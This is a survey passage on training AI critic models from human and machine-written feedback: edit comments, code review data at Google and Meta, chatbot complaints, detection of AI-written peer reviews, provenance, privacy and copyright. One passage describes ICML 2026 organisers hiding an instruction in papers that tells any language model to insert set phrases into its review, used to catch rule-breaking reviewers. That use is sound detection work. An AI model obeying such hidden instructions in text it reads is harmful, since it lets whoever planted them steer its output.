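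Schick and colleagues considered many of the comments too noisy to serve as plans, so they had a model write several new ones for each edit and kept the one that made the real edit most probable. They made most of the new comments avoid the words involved in the change so that they wouldn't give away the answer. A model trained on these comments had an average SARI score of 43.6 over six editing tasks, compared with 42.0 for one trained on the originals. SARI measures how well a model chooses which words to add, delete and keep. Comparing the trained models is a better test of the new comments than judging how well they read, because it checks whether they help a model learn the edits, but it doesn't establish that they give the editors' real reasons.

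### Professional writers' edits

Wikipedia editors mostly correct text written by people. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) instead used 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and edited by professional writers, with quality scores from 1 to 10 before and after editing. These edits were made specifically as feedback, so they address the clichés and overwrought prose that models produce. The team trained a small judge model on 1,000 of the before-and-after pairs and tested it on five sets of comparisons. The table gives its accuracy in percent, alongside that of OpenAI's o3 and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing.

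| Test set | What it compares | Edit-trained judge | o3 | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI writing | 99.8 | 67.7 | 100.0 |
| Art or Artifice | AI writing with human or other AI writing | 80.6 | 85.4 | 72.6 |
| LAMP | AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6 | 41.4 | 56.5 |
| Style Mimic | Two human writers | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| LM Arena | Two AI answers, judged by the public | 51.0 | 59.6 | 48.4 |
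| Average | | 74.3 | 64.3 | 65.0 |

The judge's overall lead comes partly from recognising AI writing. In its training pairs, the worse paragraph was always the machine's unedited draft, much as in the Reddit pairs where a machine wrote the losing text. The detector, which doesn't assess quality, got a perfect score on Synthetic Mirror. Without that set, the judge's lead over o3 shrinks from 10 points to about 4, and most of what remains comes from LAMP, the source of its training data. The judge's result on Style Mimic is more encouraging, because people wrote both texts there and the detector doesn't help. The judge did no better than guessing at predicting the public's preferences, so professional editors and ordinary users may want different things.

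The team also used the edits to improve models' writing. They trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find and replace weak phrases in a draft, had each produce 20 revisions, and used the judge to score them. Without a fixed list of criteria, nine experienced writers then ranked the original, a randomly chosen revision and the one the judge scored highest. The average ranks, in that order, were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. The writers' preferences matched the judge's scores 66 percent of the time, and 72 percent when the scores differed by more than a point.

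Choosing well therefore mattered more than revising. Even the random revision was picked from those the judge had scored at least as high as the original, so the experiment doesn't show how well the edit-trained models write without this filtering.

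## Colleagues' comments and user feedback in deployed systems

The experiments described so far used fixed collections of text. Google and Meta have also trained models on their own programmers' review comments and then given the models to those programmers, whose clicks, edits and replies provide a second kind of feedback, on the models' output. The companies can also see whether anybody acts on a suggestion, which a benchmark can't show. But companies change many things at once to improve a product, so it is hard to tell how much the review comments contributed.

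### Carrying out reviewers' comments

One of Google's systems reads a reviewer's comment on code and suggests an edit that the code's author can apply with a click. *Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023) announced the system in May 2023, and *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model is trained. The researchers insert each comment into the code at the line the reviewer chose, and the model learns to produce the edit that the code's author made in response.

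At Google, an author who accepts a comment can reply "Done." with a single click. When the team trained only on comments with that reply and no further discussion, the model's recall rose by more than 20 percent. Recall here is the share of test comments for which the model suggests the right edit while its precision stays above a set level. The figure is approximate because the team didn't isolate the effect of every change it made. The reply identifies requests that were clear enough to carry out at once, and collecting it takes no extra work.

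In the second version of the tool, the model's confidence was high enough for it to suggest an edit for 49 percent of comments. Reviewers could reject a suggestion before the author saw it, and they rejected about a third. Authors resolved 7.5 percent of all comments with the model's edits, compared with 4.9 percent in the first version, which had no such check and displayed its edits less prominently. Old review data has no equivalent of this check by a reviewer who knows what the comment meant.

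Reviewers also started rewording their comments to get the edit they wanted from the model. These comments are partly instructions to a model, so Google's newer review data no longer consists purely of messages between colleagues.

Ratings were less informative than the team had hoped. Programmers seldom clicked the thumbs-up button for edits they applied, and a thumbs-down could mean that either the edit or the reviewer's comment was unhelpful.

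Meta later built a similar system. Maddila and colleagues tested it on 206 comments and counted how often a model produced exactly the same fix as the engineer.

| Model | Pairs of comments and fixes used for training | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 59% |
| Llama, small dataset | 2,900 | 63% |
| Llama, large dataset | 64,000 | 68% |

Both Llama models had also trained on Meta's internal code, which probably explains some of their lead over GPT-4o. In one example, GPT-4o suggested an outdated function where the Llama models used Meta's current one. The comparison between the two Llama models is better evidence of the comments' effect, but the difference is only about ten test cases, and the second model could also accept longer inputs.

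In everyday use, engineers applied the larger system's fix for 19.7 percent of actionable comments, 9.2 percentage points more than with GPT-4o. In the first trial, however, reviews took over 5 percent longer because reviewers were checking the model's fixes as well as the author's code. Meta then collapsed the fixes in the reviewers' view, and the delay disappeared.

### From comments to company rules

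*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, another Google system, which critiques code. Its roughly 800,000 training examples came from comments in which a reviewer had linked to one of the company's guides to good code. The model learns to predict where a comment should go and which link it should contain, and the system uses a prepared summary of the guide as the text. The model therefore doesn't learn reviewers' vague or indirect phrasing, but it also misses any advice that the guides don't cover.

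Two problems from the audits reappeared. First, reviewers don't comment on every violation, so a correct prediction could count as a mistake. When the team checked several hundred results by hand, about 80 percent of the predictions it had been discarding for low confidence were right. Second, some comments in the training data were outdated. Soon after about 3,000 volunteers began using AutoCommenter, many complained about its advice on Python imports. Google had changed that rule in early 2022, but the training data still included comments based on the old version. Retraining would have taken too long, so the engineers blocked the outdated advice.

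Feedback on AutoCommenter's own comments then improved the system without any retraining. Only 54 percent of the comments that programmers rated had a positive rating. Fifteen developers reviewed about 370 of these comments and found recurring faults, such as asking for a missing full stop that human reviewers would let pass. The team blocked 22 links and rewrote the summaries for others, and the positive share eventually passed 80 percent.

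Most users never rated any comments, so the team also looked at how the code changed and estimated that developers resolved about 40 percent of AutoCommenter's comments. In a trial with about half of Google's developers, the tool had no detectable effect on how long reviews took.

More recent systems can use colleagues' comments without training on them. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka et al., 2026) describes Kleene, which turns old review discussions into written rules for a language model to consult. To avoid storing points a model would raise anyway, Kleene first has a model review the same code without the human comment. It keeps the discussion only if the model fails to raise the same point in up to three attempts. The model failed in 627 of 974 recorded tests, so reviewers' comments can still contain information that a capable model doesn't supply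 unprompted. Most of these discussions had already passed checks for value, so the rate for ordinary comments could be quite different.

The rules contain much that the reviewers never wrote. Asada and colleagues examined 56 clauses in 12 rules and found only 2 stated explicitly in the original discussion. Another 38 added conditions to something a reviewer had written, and they could find no source for the other 16.

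The additions can be useful. One reviewer had suggested limiting the number of IDs in a list. The rule added a reason, that work which grows with the length of a list can slow down or overload a service. Two months later, the model cited this rule to object to an error notification inside a loop, and Kleene's records show a fix. The advice was good, but it came only partly from the original reviewer's comment.

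Over 65 days, 94 of 464 rules led to at least one recorded code change. A small test suggested that rewriting discussions as rules may not be essential. A model given the original discussion caught 8 of 10 planted problems, while a model given the rule caught all 10.

### Both kinds of feedback in one system

Meta's Code Quality Score, which *A Note on Code Quality Score* describes, is especially relevant because it used both repurposed critiques and feedback on a model's output. It looks for problems such as duplicated code and unclear names. One model collects possible issues and a second model, the judge, decides which ones are worth showing. Both started as Llama 3.1 70B. The training had three stages:

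1. The team selected about 6,000 code changes with colleagues' review comments. Llama graded the comments, discarded bad ones and rewrote the rest as an AI assistant might put them. The collector then trained to reproduce the resulting reviews of about 5,000 changes.
2. Developers tried the trained collector on about 1,500 changes. They rated each issue it raised and wrote why they agreed or disagreed. Llama rewrote these remarks too, and the judge trained on the better ones.
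3. The collector reviewed the first 5,000 changes again, several times each. The judge scored the issues, and the team used pairs of higher- and lower-scoring issues to train the collector with DPO.

The judge was needed because developers were willing to criticise a single review but reluctant to compare two. Like Shepherd's paid annotators, the developers were responding to a model's mistakes.

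The table shows how well the collector did at each stage. The researchers calculated precision and recall by comparing its issues with an answer key. The numbers of correct issues are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training | Issues raised | Correct issues | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | About 16 | 11.28% | 8.14% |
| Colleagues' comments | 130 | About 14 | 11.14% | 7.62% |
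| Colleagues' comments, then DPO | 131 | About 18 | 13.48% | 9.25% |
| DPO only | 103 | About 15 | 14.56% | 7.82% |

Training on colleagues' comments had almost no effect, and DPO brought a modest improvement. The answer key must have contained about 190 issues, so the second and third rows differ by only about three issues. The figures are averages over ten runs, which reduces chance variation in the model's answers but not the uncertainty due to the test set's limited size.

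The judge itself also improved only slightly. On 100 issues that developers had approved and 100 that they had rejected, it was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for Llama without the extra training and about 50 percent for guessing. Training mainly made the judge stricter. In a separate sample of 1,000 issues, the two versions disagreed about whether 38 were valid, and the trained judge rejected 35 of those.

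### Why the final precision is so high

The complete system, with a collector at 13 percent and a judge at 62 percent, reached a precision of 78.20 percent by showing very few comments. Recall fell to 1.20 percent, or about two of the 190 issues. At that precision, the system must have shown only about three comments on some 80 code changes.

Such caution can be sensible, since programmers soon ignore a tool that is often wrong, but it makes the comparison with other models misleading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as both collector and judge, had a lower precision of 51.63 percent but a recall of 11.45 percent, so it found nearly ten times as many of the issues. The researchers credit their trained judge for their system's higher precision, but the final stage also includes many hand-written filters for particular languages and types of issue, and the published results don't separate the filters'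 effect from the judge's.

More than 5,000 engineers used the system, and about 60 percent of their ratings were positive. This percentage differs from precision because engineers rated only comments they saw, and rating was optional.

The test set also makes the flat result weak evidence that the comments were useless. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed all the issues in it, and engineers kept those on which at least two of them agreed. The engineers could see which model had proposed each issue, and nobody asked them to add issues that the models had missed. If training on colleagues' comments taught the collector to flag an issue that only a colleague would raise, the test would count it as an error.

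The study also doesn't show that feedback on model output is better than colleagues' comments, because the training method changed along with the source. Imitation training used colleagues' comments, while DPO used feedback on model output. DPO also started from the model that had already been trained to imitate colleagues, and its training pairs came from that model's reviews. Llama had rewritten both kinds of feedback, which may have removed some of the differences between them. A fairer test would turn equal amounts of each into the same kind of training pair, start from the same model, and use an answer key written by engineers who hadn't seen any model's suggestions.

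### How developers respond to coding agents

Open-source projects now produce large amounts of feedback on models' reviews through ordinary work. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,791 review comments by coding agents from 342 Python projects on GitHub. They excluded two agents with very few comments and compared the other three.

| Agent | Comments | Marked as resolved |
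|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

Whether a comment was resolved is an unreliable label for training a critic, though a developer could get thousands of such labels by treating resolved comments as good and unresolved ones as bad. The evidence comes from replies to unresolved comments. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which the code's author had answered a comment that remained unresolved.

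| What the reply showed | Discussions |
|---|---|
| The author accepted the comment | 114 |
| The code was that way on purpose | 112 |
| The comment was wrong | 67 |
| The author disputed or questioned the comment | 39 |
| The matter needed more discussion | 36 |
| The author passed it to an agent or a colleague | 31 |
| The author put it off until later | 25 |
| The author considered the drawback acceptable | 19 |
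| The code already dealt with it | 12 |
| The author dismissed it as worthless | 11 |

The other four fitted no category. In almost a quarter of the discussions, the author had accepted the advice but not closed the thread. Where the code was intentionally written that way, the agent had often missed a project-specific constraint or decision, and similar missing context makes human comments hard to learn from. These replies could be much better training data than the resolved label because they explain what the agent got wrong, but authors had replied to only 655 of the 15,652 unresolved comments.

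Resolved comments aren't always good either. Developers acted on 75.5 percent of comments that included a ready-made code edit and 64.6 percent of the others. That may be partly because an edit is easy to apply, so an agent rewarded for resolved comments could learn to favour small, convenient fixes. Ratings of clarity, conciseness and relevance hardly differed between useful and ignored comments, so better wording, the aim of CuREV's rewriting, may do little to make developers act on a review.

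A closed code review thread doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a function that should accept only positive quantities. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The programmer blocks negative numbers but forgets zero, fixes that too, and later breaks the check for zero while changing other code. The thread can stay closed throughout.

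Alenezi also tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once the line it refers to has changed. The rule was wrong for about 73 percent of the versions that still had the problem. He built the version histories to include partial and temporary fixes, so the figure doesn't measure how often the rule fails in real projects.

### Corrections in conversation

Chatbot users often give feedback too, for example by asking the model to label an axis it left blank, but usually to get a better answer in that conversation. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether such messages could also be used to train models. They used conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people mostly compare models, and WildChat, where they use them for everyday tasks.

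In LMSYS, users often praised a model for giving a harmful answer that it should have refused, so training on praise could reward harmful answers. The feedback was also hard to find. On fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36 percent of the feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

The team therefore concentrated on complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer to the user's original request, given either the request alone or also the first answer and the complaint. The team then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to produce the new answer from the original request alone. This is close to Scheurer and colleagues' imitation learning from language feedback. The table compares the two kinds of new answer on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. Higher scores are better.

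| Conversations | Model | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| LMSYS | Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench but hurt every time on WildBench. Vicuna scored below the 26.0 it had reached before this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely. This is a form of the hidden context problem. If somebody asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions being vegan, a model trained on the corrected answer may learn to give vegan recipes to people who didn't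 ask for them.

The complaints also made little difference when a reward model compared the new answers directly. On LMSYS, it preferred the answer written with the complaint 48 percent of the time when given the complaint and only 19 percent of the time without it.

### Why a later study disagrees

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that this kind of comparison underrates the feedback. To create cases with a known fault, they planted one error at a time in good answers to 500 difficult questions. For example, one error made a database command delete all users instead of only inactive ones. A model then revised the answers with or without feedback explaining the fix. The researchers also used 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

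Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had fixed the problem. In a separate test, it chose the better of the two revisions. The last column below covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not, so the right choice was clear.

| Errors | Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
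| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped every time, but the judge often failed to choose the answer that had been revised with it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this happens because models struggle to recognise errors that they can't fix on their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro easily detects errors that the much smaller Qwen3-8B misses, but it misses more of the errors that Gemini 3 Flash misses. Revisions made without feedback also contained more changes of style, which the judge seemed to favour. If this explanation is right, Liu and colleagues' reward model may have preferred polished answers that still had the fault the user complained about.

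The planted errors make this a convincing explanation of how a comparison can hide useful feedback. The evidence from real conversations is weaker because the judge and a person agreed only slightly on whether a revision had fixed the problem (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). The judge's decisions also determined which cases went into the last column, so the 34 percent is uncertain too.

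The two studies also used different feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to remove complaints that reflected one user's wishes, such as the request for a vegan recipe, and the model classified only 47.9 percent of the complaints as relevant to everyone. Liu and colleagues had no such filter. Both studies' findings can therefore be right, since a mixture of useful corrections and personal requests is noisy training data.

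The later study doesn't explain the fall on WildBench either, because it didn't train any models. It only had them revise answers after reading the complaint, which a trained model would have to anticipate. Repeating the 2025 training without the personal requests, and grading the results against known answers, would show how much of the fall came from the feedback and how much from the judge.

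## Tracing who or what wrote a critique

Google and Meta can check their records to see whether a comment came from a colleague or one of their own tools. A developer who collects critiques from the public web often has less information about who or what wrote them. A useful record of where a critique came from covers five details.

| Detail | What a developer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Type of author (person, simple bot or AI agent) | Whose standards the critique reflects |
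| Date | Whether the advice may be out of date, and whether AI writing tools existed yet |
| Version of the work | Whether the fault was there when the critic wrote |
| Later edits or deletion | Whether the critic had second thoughts |
| Rewriting by a model | Which words and reasons are the critic's own |

Suppose a reviewer asks a programmer to convert a time to UTC, the international standard, then deletes the comment after noticing that the database already stores UTC. A dataset copied before the deletion still contains the comment. A model trained on that copy learns to request a second conversion, which would make the time wrong.

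Public datasets differ in how much information they keep about each comment. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) uses one that gives each comment's account name, account type and text, with a link to the pull request. The part of CodeReviewer for training models to write comments has no pull request numbers, so its comments are hard to trace. Lin and colleagues used the other part instead, downloaded the pull requests from GitHub and searched them for the comments' text. This gave them the names they needed to weight comments by the writer's experience. It also let them remove 1,207 bot comments from the largest portion of their data, less than 1 percent of that portion.

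### AI-written peer reviews

A peer reviewer who uses a chatbot posts the result under their own account, so researchers have to look for signs in the text. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) counted adjectives in reviews they had a language model write and in reviews from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then worked out which mixture of the two best explained the adjective counts in newer reviews.

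For example, suppose that "commendable" appears in 1 percent of human sentences, 10 percent of machine-written ones and 2 percent of a conference's sentences. If α is the machine-written share, then

0.01 × (1 − α) + 0.10 × α = 0.02,

which gives an α of about 11 percent. Using many adjectives at once makes the estimate more reliable. Liang and colleagues estimated that a model had written or substantially changed 6.5 percent of sentences at CoRL 2023, a robotics conference, 9.1 percent at NeurIPS 2023, 10.6 percent at ICLR 2024 and 16.9 percent at EMNLP 2023, a language processing conference. For the first three, the same method gave 1.6 to 2.4 percent on reviews from before ChatGPT, so a small part of each figure is probably error. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no clear increase.

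In tests, the estimate barely changed when a model lightly proofread a review, but it did change when a model expanded a reviewer's notes. Some of these sentences may therefore express a person's judgement in a model's words. Developers also can't use the method to identify which reviews to discard.

Later studies classify reviews one at a time. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) applied a detector from Pangram, a company that sells such tools, to the reviews for ICLR 2026. The detector labelled 15,899 reviews as fully AI-written and found some AI involvement in more than half. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (Shen and Wang, 2026) trained a classifier on reviews from 2021 and imitations written by a DeepSeek model. The classifier flagged 7 percent of sampled reviews from ICLR 2024 and 20 percent from ICLR 2025. It also flagged 12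 percent of 2025 reviews at *Nature Communications*, so journals seem to have followed the conferences after a delay.

*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that uses a review's content as well as its wording. It compares the review's points with those in AI-written reviews of the same paper, because different models tend to raise the same points. The detector labelled 5 percent of the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers as fully AI-written, while Pangram's detector labelled 24 percent.

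The organisers of ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, instead hid an instruction in each submitted paper telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person would almost never use both by chance. They caught 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, from reviewers who had agreed not to use language models.

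The table gives each method's error rates. The figures for Pangram come from *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* by Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), who tested five detectors on reviews of known origin.

| Method | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective counts (Liang and colleagues) | The estimated share is off by less than 2.4 points in tests | Included in the same figure |
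| Pangram's detector | 0% of human reviews, 3.1% of human reviews polished by a model | 1.7% of fully AI-written reviews |
| Shen and Wang's classifier | 2 of 3,824 ICLR reviews from 2022 and 2023 | Unknown for models other than DeepSeek's |
| Sem-Detect | 0.7% of human reviews, under 3.5% of polished ones | 9% for familiar models, about 34% for unfamiliar ones |
| Hidden instructions | A 0.01% chance of flagging even one innocent reviewer | Up to about 20% of direct copying for most models, and anyone who removes the phrases |

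Even with error rates this low, the accuracy of Pangram's 21 percent figure for ICLR 2026 depends on how reviewers used their chatbots. If everyone else had written their own review and asked a model to polish only the language, the true share would be about 19 percent, with false alarms making up the rest. However, Saha and colleagues found that with looser instructions, or with the paper attached, models often added new points while polishing. Pangram labelled around 20 percent of such reviews as AI-written, so if half of all ICLR reviews were of this kind, they would account for about 10 of the 21 percentage points. It also labelled as AI-written over 90 percent of reviews that a model had expanded from a person's main points.

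Sem-Detect may instead undercount AI-written reviews, since it misses about a third of those by unfamiliar models. Correcting for that would raise its estimate from 5 percent to roughly 8 percent, still far below Pangram's figure. Most of the gap comes from the 61 percent of reviews in the sample that Sem-Detect labeled human but polished. It also gives that label to 35 percent of purely human reviews, so it probably overestimates polishing.

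The ICML trap is a good way to avoid false accusations, but it evidently missed many AI-written reviews, so it is a poor way to count them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey, taken after the conference, in which 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model. The survey doesn't show how many reviews the trap missed, because it counted reviewers rather than reviews and included uses that may have left no machine-written text. The 1,486 people who answered may also not be typical.

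### Bots and agents in code review

GitHub helps more than conferences do because it labels each account as a user or a bot, but it doesn't distinguish AI agents from simple bots that report test results. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) manually looked up every bot in 300 projects and identified 16 AI reviewers. These had started 55.7 percent of the 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code.

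The researchers chose projects in which agents had reviewed at least 100 pull requests, so that share doesn't represent GitHub as a whole. But the conversations go back to 2022, before these agents existed, so the share in those projects was probably higher by November 2025, when the study period ended. Across all of GitHub, Copilot alone does more than one in five code reviews, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

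Agents are especially common as reviewers of other agents' code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds that agents wrote 72 percent of 39,122 review comments on AI-written pull requests in popular projects. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 pull requests with an AI author and at least one AI reviewer. In 208,145 of them, the same product was both author and reviewer. The number of such pull requests rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third. According to AInauten's *Copilot code review*, GitHub has since let Copilot automatically review pull requests from bots, including those from its own agent.

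Some agents post from a person's account, so the account name doesn't identify them, but they leave a standard line or link in the text. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) checked several kinds of evidence by hand on recent data. Matches on a known bot account were right in all 92 cases. Matches on a signature in the message were right 90.5 percent of the time, and matches on a suffix in the author's name were right 86.8 percent of the time. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) quotes a precision of 94 percent for AIDev, a widely used dataset of agents' pull requests that combines several of these clues.

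These figures don't count the agents that a method misses. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb discarded 38 percent of their candidate pull requests, nearly all because the only clue was a branch name, which anyone can choose. Agents can also run inside GitHub Actions, the site's system for automating routine tasks. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) found traces of such agents in more than 6,000 of 196,000 projects. Some agents post from generic bot accounts, so a researcher who excludes those accounts as routine automation may miss these agents. None of these methods detects comments that a programmer copies from a chatbot and posts as their own.

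People are also writing less when they review code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks open-source projects for AI research. People still reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without detected AI use, as in early 2024, but wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code.

Machine-written text is harder to measure on forums. Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT within a week of its release, in December 2022, but people who break the rule don't label their answers. New questions there have also fallen steeply since then, which leaves fewer recent human corrections to collect. Error rates from peer reviews don't apply to forums, because the reviews that Saha and colleagues used averaged about 350 words and a forum correction may be a single sentence.

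### Learning from earlier models

A model trained on recent critiques assumed to be human may therefore be learning partly from older models. That doesn't necessarily make the critiques worse. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI-written reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. But a developer who wants AI critiques can choose a good model and generate them. Unlabelled AI critiques come from whatever models and instructions reviewers happened to use, and the developer mistakes them for evidence of what people think.

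In code review, Zhong and colleagues found that over 95 percent of agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects, while people also asked about the reasons for a change, discussed tests and explained conventions. Programmers adopted 56.5 percent of the code that human reviewers suggested but 16.6 percent of what agents suggested. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima and Bangash, 2026) found that the more comments bots made on a pull request, the lower the comments' average quality. In peer review, AI-written critiques are more generous. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) gives Pangram's average scores for ICLR 2026 as 4.4 in fully AI-written reviews and 4.1 in human ones.

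These differences can grow when each model's comments become training data for the next. Suppose that people explain a convention in 20 percent of their comments, and that a trained model does so half as often as its training data. A model trained only on people's comments explains conventions 10 percent of the time. Now let agents write 56 percent of the data, as in the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied. If x is the current model's rate in percent, the next model's rate is

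0.5 × (0.44 × 20 + 0.56 × x).

The rate falls from 10 percent to 7.2, then 6.4, and settles at about 6.1. If training reproduced the data perfectly, the factor of 0.5 would be 1 and the rate would climb back to 20 percent, because people keep adding their own comments. So the loop amplifies training errors, but a steady supply of human comments limits their effect.

The calculation is only an illustration, since none of these studies compared training a model with and without the AI-written critiques. It also concerns critic models, and the effect of such a loop on a model's own work would depend on whether developers use the critic to reward that work.

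AI-written reviews also make it less useful to collect several reviews of the same paper, which is one of the better remedies for disagreement between reviewers. Liang and colleagues found more signs of AI writing in reviews that resembled the other reviews of the same paper. If two reviewers both ask a chatbot, their agreement may seem independent when it mostly reflects what chatbots tend to say. AI-written reviews can also weaken tests of AI critics. Fang and colleagues measured how close ProReviewer came to human scores on papers from ICLR 2026, but a model may have chosen some of those "human" scores.

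Anyone who knows that developers train on public comments could post misleading ones on purpose, or use several accounts to make a view look common. A developer has some chance of noticing this only if the comments come with dates and account histories.

### What a record reveals about the reviewer

The details that make a critique traceable can also expose its writer. Many peer reviewers are anonymous so that they can criticise a senior colleague without fear of retaliation. In November 2025, a software fault at OpenReview exposed the names of anonymous reviewers, including those for ICLR 2026. A developer who stores names next to reviews creates another place the names could leak from.

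Removing names doesn't make critiques anonymous if their text is public. Lin and colleagues recovered the details of GitHub comments by searching for their exact words, and anyone could use the same search to find out who wrote a comment in a dataset without names. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* replaces each reviewer's name with a code and publishes only overall patterns, which is safer. A consistent code still links all of one person's comments, so identifying who wrote one would identify who wrote the rest.

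Writing style can also help identify who or what wrote a critique. Saha and colleagues tried to detect AI-written reviews with 38 measures of style, such as variety of vocabulary, the proportion of verbs and ease of reading. Researchers have also used such measures to identify a text's author. If someone posts on GitHub under their own name and reviews papers anonymously, others can compare the two sets of writing. Having a model reword a review may hide the writer's style, but it also removes the evidence that a person wrote it.

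Whatever data protection law requires, a developer can reduce the privacy risk by recording the type of account instead of the name, and the month instead of the exact time. But this makes it harder to weight comments by experience or match a review to the right draft.

### The cost of better records

The simplest way to avoid AI-written critiques is to use only old ones. Saha and colleagues used human reviews from 2017 or earlier, and Duarte and colleagues used reviews from 2021 and 2022. A cut-off at ChatGPT's release is easy to apply but excludes many reviews. Liang and colleagues list 58,696 ICLR reviews from the six conferences before that date, whereas ICLR 2026 alone had more than 70,000. Old code reviews also recommend outdated functions, and they don't criticize the mistakes that today's coding agents make.

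Detectors allow a developer to keep newer data. Saha and colleagues consider an error rate of 3 percent on polished reviews far too high for punishing reviewers, and ICLR used detectors only to decide which papers and reviews people should check. A developer cleaning a dataset can accept more errors, because a false alarm only removes a usable review and doesn't lead to anyone being accused. Disguised AI text is the larger risk. After a commercial tool had reworded AI-written reviews to sound human, Pangram's detector labelled 45 percent as AI-written and another 48 percent as mixed. Discarding reviews labelled mixed as well would remove most of the disguised reviews, but also about a quarter of the human reviews that a model had only polished.

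Asking people to disclose their use of AI is easy, but it relies on their honesty. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 118 AI policies among the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. About half of these policies require disclosure. Labels are much more reliable when the organisers generate the AI text themselves. According to King and Worthington, the AAAI-26 conference added one clearly marked AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

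A website could also sign each critique cryptographically, which would let anyone verify which account posted it, when, and whether the text had changed since. Conference reviewers would have to stay anonymous to readers, so the conference would need to store their names securely. A signature can't show who thought of the criticism, because a reviewer who pastes in a chatbot's answer would still get a valid signature.

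A developer who keeps the original of each rewritten critique can check the rewrite for invented reasons or lost details, and storing both takes little space. This works when the developer does the rewriting, as with CuREV, but when a reviewer polishes a draft before posting it, only the reviewer has the original. Originals can also contain insults, names or remarks that the writer later deleted. To honour a deletion, the developer has to find and remove the original and every rewritten copy, and may need to retrain any model already trained on the text.

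## Licences, consent and the law

A developer who stores critiques or copies them for training needs the owners' permission or an exception in copyright law. One training example can have several owners. It may come from a project under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the project's "software and associated documentation files" if they keep the copyright notice.

| Part of the example | Usual owner | Covered by the MIT licence? |
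|---|---|---|
| Original code | The programmers who wrote it, or their employers | Yes |
| Reviewer's comment | The reviewer or the reviewer's employer | Not by itself |
| Revised code | The programmer who revised it, or an employer | Yes, once it is part of the project |
| A model's rewrite of the comment | The reviewer, as far as the original wording survives | Not by itself |

A comment like "Same here" is probably too short for copyright to protect, but a two-page peer review isn't. In *Clarify the copyright status of reviews*, a user called akhmerov warned SciPost, a scientific publisher, that copyright is likely to cover referee reports in most countries. Licensing reports that are already public would therefore require the reviewers' permission.

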